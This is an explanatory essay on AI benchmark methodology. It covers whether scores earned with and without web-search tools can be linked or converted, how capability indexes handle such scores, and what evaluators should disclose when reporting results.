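One could object that this testing is misguided, because a model with a search engine is a different system whose ability is a different construct, so nobody should expect the questions to measure the same thing in both conditions. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, lean toward this view for agents. They treat the model and scaffold together as the test taker, and note that any estimate of the model's ability partly reflects the scaffold.

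The objection seems right for claims about usefulness, since the buyer is choosing the whole system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people treat the same benchmark score as a property of the model in one argument and of the whole agent in another. Defining the agent as the test taker at least removes that confusion.

Anyone who accepts the objection also has to give up the common claim that a tool gain shows an ability has grown, because the scores with and without tools would measure different things. The gain would still measure how many more questions the system answered. Invariance would also still matter when comparing systems that all have tools. On the coding test SWE-bench Pro, adding one search component to otherwise identical software reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

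The objection is also partly testable. If searching is a separate ability, a statistical model with two abilities should fit the with-tools answers better than a model with one. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses confirmatory factor analysis, which tests hypotheses of this kind, to study what whole collections of benchmarks measure. Applying the method to tool use would require many more AI models than most evaluators have.

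A cruder check is feasible with a dozen models. The evaluator ranks them on the anchor questions and on the look-up questions, with and without search. If the order stays roughly the same on the anchors but changes on the look-ups, search has probably added a second ability without replacing the first. There is some evidence that models' relative abilities can stay similar when the scaffold, the software that runs them, changes. Bulut estimated models' abilities on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from every scaffold except the benchmark's reference one, and for 25 models these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with their abilities in the reference scaffold. But the models had tools in all of those scaffolds, so the result doesn't show what happens when the tools are taken away.

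If the order holds on the anchor questions, an evaluator can reasonably use them to compare reasoning across the two conditions, and score the look-up questions separately.

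## Deciding whether one score can be converted into the other

Companies often publish a score only with tools or only without them, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% on HLE with tools. Someone who wants to compare that score with one from a model tested only without tools might look for a formula that converts one into the other. Psychometricians call such a formula a link. A link is easy to calculate, but DePascale and Gong warn that the calculation produces results even when the two tests measure different things.

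### Equating, concordance and prediction

Equating is the strictest kind of link. It lets people use scores from two tests interchangeably. Testing companies equate the versions of an exam that they give on different dates, because the versions differ slightly in difficulty.

A concordance matches scores on tests that measure similar things but follow different designs. In *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, Dorans gives the example of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests. A concordance table helps a college set similar cutoffs on both. The calculation can be the same as for equating, but the result depends more on whose scores were used. Even with the table, a student's SAT score isn't interchangeable with an ACT score.

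Prediction only estimates one score from other information. According to DePascale and Gong, that information doesn't have to come from a similar test, or from a test at all. An evaluator could predict a model's with-tools score from its no-tools score, its release date and its developer, without assuming that any of these measures the same ability as the with-tools score.

### Why tools rule out equating

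*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists six requirements for equating, which come from decades of work by Frederic Lord, Paul Holland, Neil Dorans and others.

| Requirement | Meaning | Scores with and without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Fails if many questions are look-ups |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, scoring and aids are the same | Always fails |
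| Equal and high reliability | Both scores are precise, and equally so | Fails if tools push most scores close to 100% |
| Equity | Test takers have no reason to prefer either test | Fails if some models search better than others |
| Population invariance | The same formula works for every group | Probably fails across developers |
| Symmetry | Converting a score there and back returns the original | Holds if the evaluator uses the right formula |

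Tools and browsing count as part of the test conditions, so a conversion between scores with and without them can't be equating in the strict sense, however well the numbers fit. But Moses describes the requirements for equating as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly, so how far the scores fall short of each one still matters.

Different test conditions don't always change scores much. In *Detecting the Impact of Remote Proctored At-Home Testing Using Propensity Score Weighting*, Miao, Cao and Walker (2024) found only small effects, with no consistent direction, when people took three professional licensing exams at home under remote supervision. The permitted aids didn't change, so a conversion would have had little to correct.

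A model's scores on the same benchmark can differ a lot even when neither test involves tools. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose published score was 65%. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them. The 10-point gap is larger than each of four of the nine tool gains in the opening section's HLE table, so a formula fitted to scores from several laboratories may partly reflect differences in how the laboratories test, as well as the effect of tools.

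Equity fails on HLE, and no conversion formula can fix that. DeepSeek's model ranks sixth of the nine models in that table without tools and third with them, so DeepSeek would have good reason to prefer the test with tools. Any sensible conversion keeps the models in the same order, so it can't move DeepSeek's model from sixth place to third.

### Converting a score of 50

Suppose a group of models takes the same test in both conditions. Their no-tools scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and their with-tools scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 8. A linear link matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from their means:

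with-tools score = 55 + (8/10) × (no-tools score − 40)

A no-tools score of 50 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it converts to 55 + 8 = 63. Running the formula backward converts 63 back to 50.

The simplest design for linking two tests is to give both to the same test takers, as is done here. This is easier with models than with people.

Equipercentile linking, a more flexible method, matches scores at the same percentile. *Technical Aspects of Links* (National Research Council, 1999) explains that it adjusts the whole distribution of one test to the other, so it can fit a curved relationship between the two sets of scores. But it needs many test takers, and with nine models the 90th percentile depends almost entirely on one or two of them.

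People often confuse linking with regression, the usual method of prediction. *Module 36 Scaling II* (2025) quotes a textbook that describes linear equating as regressing one test on the other. The table shows how the two methods differ when the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8.

| | Linear link | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 without tools becomes | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Converting that back gives | 50.0 | 46.4 |
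| Standard deviation of the converted scores | 8.0 | 6.4 |

Regression pulls each estimate toward the mean, because a model that is one standard deviation above average without tools will usually be slightly less than that above average with them. It is therefore the better method for estimating one model's missing score, but the wrong one for converting a whole leaderboard, because the converted scores would be too close together. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of models score above 63 with tools, but only about 11% of the regression estimates are above 63.

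Regression also gives the standard deviation of the errors, which here is 8 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 4.8 points. The predicted 61.4 therefore has a 95% range of about 52 to 71, even if the evaluator knows the means, spreads and correlation exactly.

### When each developer needs its own line

Suppose one developer trains its models heavily for search and another hardly does. At any no-tools score, the first developer's with-tools scores are 5 points above the line, and the second's are 5 points below it.

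| Formula used | 50 without tools becomes |
|---|---|
| Everyone's line | 63 |
| First developer's line | 68 |
| Second developer's line | 58 |

The common line's prediction of 63 is 5 points too high for one developer and 5 points too low for the other. Testing more of their models would give a more precise estimate of the line but wouldn't remove these errors. The 10-point gap between the developers is as large as the change the line predicts from a 12.5-point difference in no-tools scores.

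Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of this problem. One of them, in its usual form, is the root-mean-square gap between the groups' lines and the common line at a given score, divided by the standard deviation of the target scores. With half the models from each developer, the result is 5/8, or about 0.63 standard deviations. A value of zero would mean that one formula worked equally well for both groups.

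Something like this is likely in practice, since developers decide how much to train their models to search and which tools to use in training. On BrowseComp, tools added 49 points to DeepSeek's score and 29 to MiniMax's. Fitting a separate line for each developer would help if there were enough models, but in the HLE table only Anthropic has more than one.

A formula fitted to this year's models may also fail next year, because developers may train more for search, search engines may change, and more answers may leak onto the web. For very strong models, the line in the example gives impossible results, converting any no-tools score above 96.25 into a with-tools score above 100.

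The HLE scores allow a small test of this. A regression line fitted to the four models in Anthropic's April card underestimates the scores of four of the five models in DeepSeek's August card. The five scored an average of 2.5 points higher than predicted, and DeepSeek's own model scored 6.6 points higher. Because the cards come from different companies as well as different months, the passage of time may not be the reason.

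### Using a looser link

A formula can still be useful for predicting a missing score, as long as the evaluator tests it on models that were not used to fit it. For each of the nine models on HLE, the table compares the actual with-tools score to the score predicted by a regression line fitted to the other eight.

| Model | Actual | Predicted | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | 63.6 | −1.1 |
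| Claude Fable 5 | 63.0 | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 56.8 | +5.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.0 | 55.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 60.0 | 54.3 | −5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 53.4 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 53.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1 | 53.5 | +1.4 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for guessing the average of the other eight, so no-tools scores do improve the predictions. But the predictions put Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, when it was 8.6 points behind.

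Leaving out one model at a time also makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because three of Anthropic's models remain to help predict the fourth. A line fitted to only the five models from other developers predicts 58.0% for Mythos Preview and 57.2% for Fable 5, which are 6.7 and 5.8 points too low. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.12 among those five models, compared with 0.84 among all nine. The five have similar no-tools scores, which lowers the correlation, but the formula still depends heavily on Anthropic's models. An evaluator should therefore leave out a whole developer at a time, and also fit the formula to older models and test it on newer ones.

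A line fitted to the same nine models can predict the no-tools scores missing from Anthropic's product page. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, so its predicted score without them is about 46%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 55%. That interval includes the no-tools scores of eight of the nine models, so the prediction barely narrows down where Astra would rank. For Fable 5.2, the prediction is 64%, with an interval from 50% to 79%. The interval is wider because Fable 5.2 scored almost 10 points above any of the nine, and nobody knows whether the relationship is still linear at scores that high.

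Links can also continue a series of scores after a change in the rules. The evaluator reruns some of the older models under the new rules, then adjusts the scores of those it can't rerun by the average change. If eight models change by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of that average is about 0.7 points, but the error for any other single model is about 2.1. The link is therefore much better for following the general trend than for deciding which of two old models was stronger.

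Two models are hardly enough to work out a conversion between scores. Mythos Preview gained 10.1 points and GPT-5.4 gained 7.0 under the revised conditions on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Adding the average of about 8.6 to another model's old score could easily give a result that is wrong by several points.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Combining many benchmarks into a single scale can seem to avoid the need for a conversion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α (its discrimination).

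Two models don't need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*.

Neither version has a term for tools. Ho and colleagues left out the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, but they used outside results from varying setups. When they had scores for a model in several settings, they took the highest. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes the same rule for the current index, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Its examples of settings are thinking effort and the company hosting the model, and it doesn't mention tools.

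Taking a model's highest score makes sense for measuring the most it can do. But if this rule covers scores both with and without tools, the comparison will usually use the with-tools score for a model tested both ways and a lower, no-tools score for a model tested only without them. Testing a model in more settings also gives it more chances to score high by luck. If two settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, taking the higher score adds about 1 point on average.

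Mixing conditions distorts the index more when a benchmark has a lower slope. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If tools raise a score from 50% to 60%, the model looks about 5 index points more capable on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 2 points more capable on one with ARC-AGI's. The effect on the overall index would be smaller because other benchmarks count too. Epoch AI takes the index's HLE scores from an outside leaderboard, so there may be little mixing in them if that leaderboard tests every model the same way.

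The alternative is to enter the two conditions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. The effect of tools is then treated as lower difficulty instead of higher capability, and a model with only one of the scores isn't penalized for lacking the other. But the same questions now count twice for models with both scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark in two is essentially the same as doubling its weight. If a model has scores on four benchmarks and the evaluator splits one of them, that benchmark supplies two of the model's five scores. Any quirks in the questions also affect both conditions, so treating the two scores as independent evidence makes the estimate look too precise.

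An evaluator could avoid the double counting by choosing in advance whether the score with tools or the score without them counts when a model has both. Epoch AI's index follows a similar rule for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It lists the original and revised versions as separate benchmarks but uses only the revised score when a model has both.

Separate entries still don't avoid the conversion problem. Because each model has only one capability, the formula implies a fixed relationship between its two expected scores:

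logit(with tools) = α₂(D₁ − D₂) + (α₂/α₁) × logit(no tools)

Here the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the no-tools and with-tools benchmarks. Suppose both slopes are 0.1, and tools lower the difficulty from 150 to 144. Any model expected to score 50% without tools is then expected to score 65% with them, regardless of who developed it. Using the common scale therefore means assuming population invariance without testing it.

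Ho and colleagues found signs that this assumption is too simple. Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The formula still predicted most benchmarks fairly well, so one number is a reasonable summary of general ability. It is much less suitable for measuring the differences between developers' models that matter for tool gains.

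They also used their scale to predict how long a task a model could handle, measured by how long people take to complete it. They fitted the relationship to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. It explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. But a random split puts old and new models in both groups, so it can't show whether the relationship will last. The risk appeared in a separate test, where a trend in capability fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because developers had begun training models to reason at length.

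An evaluator could instead estimate more than one ability for each model. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four, including one for long agentic tasks. It also treats each level of thinking effort as a separate test taker instead of keeping only the best score. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version with a single ability. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark. Repeated runs gave different answers until they added assumptions about which test takers should do better, and even then four of the ten runs placed some human groups and older models differently. The agentic ability also doesn't measure tool gain, because it comes from different tasks instead of the same tasks with and without tools.

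Separate indexes for scores with and without tools need less data. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from one domain, such as mathematics. Doing the same for benchmarks taken with tools could show that a model does relatively better with tools than other models do. It couldn't show how much tools help overall, because each index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

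### Convert, predict or keep apart

Before fitting any formula, the evaluator should decide how large an error would change the conclusion. An error of 5 points matters a great deal when comparing two models 3 points apart, but much less when separating models that score around 20% from those that score around 60%.

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The questions measure the same thing in both conditions, both scores are reliable, and every developer's models follow nearly the same line | Convert, and call the result a concordance |
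| The formula works on developers and newer models left out of the fit, with errors small enough for the purpose | Predict, and publish the error |
| Anything else | Keep the scores apart |

Converting one score into the other is rarely justified when only one was obtained with web search. It is more likely to be justified when the difference is small, such as a higher token limit that models seldom reach. The evaluator should check whether conversion is still justified whenever a new generation of models comes out.

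Prediction can give a rough estimate of a missing score if the model resembles those used to fit the formula. Even then, the estimate may be precise enough to show only large differences, as with GPT-6 Astra on HLE.

One score should never be converted into the other when the claim is about tool use itself, because a formula based on other models can't be used to tell whether this model searches unusually well or badly. The same applies to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, where the main concern is a model that doesn't fit the usual pattern. If the model is still available, running it in the missing condition is usually easier than building a reliable conversion.

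## Reporting scores so that others can compare them

Readers can distinguish scores obtained under different conditions only if they know which condition each score was obtained under. They usually can't rerun the model, so they depend on what the evaluator publishes with the score.

### What the record needs

The table sets out a record for a with-tools score. The details in the middle column are invented.

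| Entry | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, hosting company, high reasoning effort, safeguards on | The same model name can cover different systems |
| Tools | Web search, page fetching, Python 3.13 with a list of packages | "With tools" covers many conditions |
| Search | Provider, five results per query, run on November 3–5 | Search engines differ, and the web changes |
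| Blocked sites | Version 4 of the list, and how to get it | A shorter list may let in more leaked answers |
| Limits | 1 million tokens and 60 minutes per question; 3% of attempts ran out | A bigger budget can raise the score by itself |
| Context handling | Older work summarized every 100,000 tokens | A model may lose reasoning it needs |
| Attempts | One per question, in each of three runs | Taking the best of several attempts raises the score |
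| Grader | Model, version, prompt, and agreement with human graders | Graders may disagree about the same answer |
| Tool calls | At least one in 83% of attempts | A model that ignores its tools is hardly a test of them |
| Leaked answers | 14 flagged, 9 confirmed, those questions rerun with the pages blocked | Evaluators rescore leaked answers in different ways |
| No-tools score | 41.0% on the same questions with the same grader | Without it, nobody can calculate the tool gain |

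The hosting company matters because two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from institutes in nine countries and the European Union. One host might allow a shorter context, or compress the model's weights to save money.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than the tools do. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly has a 76% chance of getting it right at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁴).

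The evaluator should also say which questions they used to choose the prompt and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, tuning the setup on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. On HLE, that would leave 500 to 750 of the 2,500 questions, and the standard error of a score of 60% would rise from about 1 percentage point to about 2. The network adds that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and keep most of the precision.

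### What evaluators publish now

ARC Prize publishes a nearly full record for the conditions it tests. Its leaderboard lists a model's Standard and Provider Adapter scores separately and names the harness for each. Public configuration files give the model, reasoning level and token limits, and would list any tools. For ARC-AGI-3, anyone can replay the model's moves in each game. When ARC Prize leaves out a reasoning level, it promises to explain why. Scores that developers submit go on a separate community leaderboard, and most of them are unverified. The main weakness is that each official score comes from a single run, so readers can't tell how much it would change in a second run.

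Artificial Analysis runs the models itself and publishes its prompts, graders and turn limits. For GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it names the search provider (Brave), the number of results per search (five) and the version of every software package in the sandbox. It also tells readers not to compare scores on its HLE-Diamond test directly with scores on its older HLE test, because HLE-Diamond uses 1,000 revised questions, including some with images, while the older test uses 2,158 text-only questions.

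Models tested under the same rules can still have different token budgets. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows, which may be the fairest rule available. It also runs HLE-Diamond only without tools, so the result can't show how much a model gains from them. Its separate test of search services does allow that comparison, because it runs each model once with no search tools and then in a fixed harness with search and page fetching.

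For tests it runs itself, Epoch AI publishes the settings and, in most cases, the full logs. The record of a test should include the required answer format because it can affect scores. According to Epoch AI's notes, some models scored about 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't put their answers in the required form. For results from other organizations, Epoch AI links each number to its source but has much less information about how the test was run. Readers can follow the link to check whether the model had tools or browsing, but that information may be missing from the source.

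Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers much of the list for HLE: the tools, token limit, context handling, blocked sites, grader and no-tools score. But Anthropic used this setup only for its own models, so these details don't apply to the competitors' scores in the same table.

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to give all these sources one format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes four blocks of information: who produced the result, which model they tested, the generation settings, and what the score means. Contributors can attach individual answers, and when two results conflict, the database keeps both. They can also leave fields blank, because requiring every field would exclude most existing results. In the data collected so far, model providers named the platform serving the model only 2% of the time, and gave important settings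 such as temperature (how random the model's word choices are) less than 25% of the time. A with-tools score could therefore enter the database with hardly any description of the tools. Unlike a bare number on a company's blog, a blank field at least shows readers what is missing.

### Standards for people and guidance for AI

Psychologists and educators have had written rules about changed test conditions for decades. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, ask testers to document departures from standard procedure and report them to the people who use the scores. They call a change a modification, rather than an accommodation, if it alters what the test measures. Allowing web search on a test of recall is therefore a modification, and evaluators should not report the result as an ordinary score on the same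 test.

The International Test Commission's guidelines on computer and internet testing describe four levels of supervision, from tests that anyone can open online to tests taken in a secure center. They also call for evidence before paper and computer versions of a test are treated as equivalent. The two versions should be equally reliable and correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow, and their averages and spreads should match unless the tester has adjusted for the difference. Few AI companies could provide such evidence for scores with and without tools, and the scores would probably not meet the requirement on averages and spreads.

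Official guidance for AI is newer and less settled. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers language models and agents, and compliance is voluntary. It treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice because models may look up the answers, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026). Its recommendations also include reporting uncertainty and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers.

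The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including the grader's, and record the model version, host, prompts, settings and exact version of the test code. It excludes agents and tool use from its scope, though it notes that many of the same practices apply. This gap is unfortunate because tool use accounts for most of the entries in the table above.

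The guidance usefully distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how they are graded. Grading should always be the same, but the conditions for producing answers can reasonably differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do. Published scores on HLE and its Diamond version often don't meet even the grading requirement, since Anthropic, Meta and Artificial Analysis each used a different grader. Graders may agree on nearly every short answer, but their agreement needs to be checked.

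### Whether to flag unusual scores

American testing companies once flagged scores that people with disabilities had earned with extra time. In 1999 Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, sued ETS over the flag on his score from a business school admissions test. ETS settled in 2001 and stopped flagging extra time on several of its tests, and the College Board did the same for the SAT in 2003.

Supporters of the flag argued that without it, a college might treat two scores as interchangeable when they weren't. Critics replied that it revealed a disability and encouraged colleges to discount a score that might be valid. The 1999 edition of the *Standards* said that testers should not flag scores if there was credible evidence that they were comparable. Otherwise, testers should say specifically what had changed, where the law allowed it.

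The privacy argument doesn't apply to a language model's search tool. A weaker form of the worry about stigma does apply, because an asterisk on one score implies that the other is the normal one. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about whether scores with or without retained reasoning are the normal ones. ARC Prize avoids settling this by labeling both scores and stating what each harness measures.

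Other leaderboards should also name the condition on every score and rank models within one condition at a time. If a model has no score in that condition, its cell should stay empty, even when a higher score from another condition exists. Scores with no recorded condition can go in a separate list. If an evaluator shows that the difference between two conditions hardly matters, the leaderboard can merge their columns.

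### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Publishing some of these details, such as logs, can make the test easier to game. Logs contain questions and often answers, which could end up in training data or in another model's search results. Epoch AI therefore puts its logs behind a CAPTCHA, and for FrontierMath it shows only the logs for ten public questions. A CAPTCHA should stop ordinary crawlers, though perhaps not a capable browsing agent.

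Publishing a blocklist shows people where to find the answers. An evaluator could instead publish the number of blocked addresses and a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, then share the list privately with other evaluators. They could use the fingerprint to confirm that they had the same version.

Developers could also train a model to score well with a published harness or grader. Knowing the search provider or the token limit probably doesn't help much with unseen questions. Knowing the grader helps more, especially for long reports, where a model might learn to write what a particular grader scores highly. Artificial Analysis divides the grading of its simulated consulting projects among three models from different companies, which reduces the benefit of training for any one of them.

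Evaluators can use hidden questions to check for this sort of gaming. ARC Prize accepts an outside submission to its verified leaderboard only if the submission's scores on public and hidden tasks roughly agree. The permitted gap is 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets differ more in difficulty. A system tuned to the public tasks would tend to do worse than expected on the hidden ones, whether or not its developer had read the testing policy.

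Secrecy makes another kind of gaming easier. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good harnesses and publishes only the best result. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the published score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Readers can't allow for this unless they know about the other nine. On balance, evaluators should publish the settings in full and protect the questions, the answers and anything that points to them.

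### Reading a model announcement

Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. Before comparing that score with others, a reader should check which tools, if any, the other models used.

| Compared with | Score | Condition | Fable 5.2's lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | With tools, same table | 6.5 | Keep |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | With tools, same table | 8.6 | Keep |
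| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | With tools, same table, another developer | 17.0 | Keep, with a caution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | With tools, April card | 9.5 | Keep, with a caution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools, April card | 17.4 | Strike out |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 60.0% | With tools, but none named | 14.2 | Keep only as a rough guide |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | No tools | 31.5 | Strike out |

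One of the two leads of about 17 points is weaker evidence than the other because it compares a model that had tools with a model that didn't. Excluding such mismatched pairs also removes the largest lead in the table.

The reader can then consider how much the remaining differences in conditions might matter. The leads over Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are the most secure, assuming Anthropic gave its own models the same tools and budget. If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, the standard error of each lead is about 1.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The comparison with Mythos Preview spans seven months, during which the web, the blocklist and the harness could have changed.

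Readers need to find out who tested GPT-6 Astra and with which tools. The largest gain from tools in the opening section's HLE table was 17.3 points, so a harness in which Astra's tools barely worked could, in principle, account for Fable 5.2's whole lead. That would be an extreme case, and a smaller disadvantage would still leave Fable 5.2 ahead.

At most, the scores show that Fable 5.2 with tools answers more HLE questions correctly than Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 with tools, and probably more than GPT-6 Astra with tools. They don't show that it knows more or searches better, because either claim would also need no-tools scores. A no-tools ranking on HLE-Diamond would help show whether it knows more, but subtracting those scores from Anthropic's with-tools scores wouldn't measure the gain from tools, because the questions are different.
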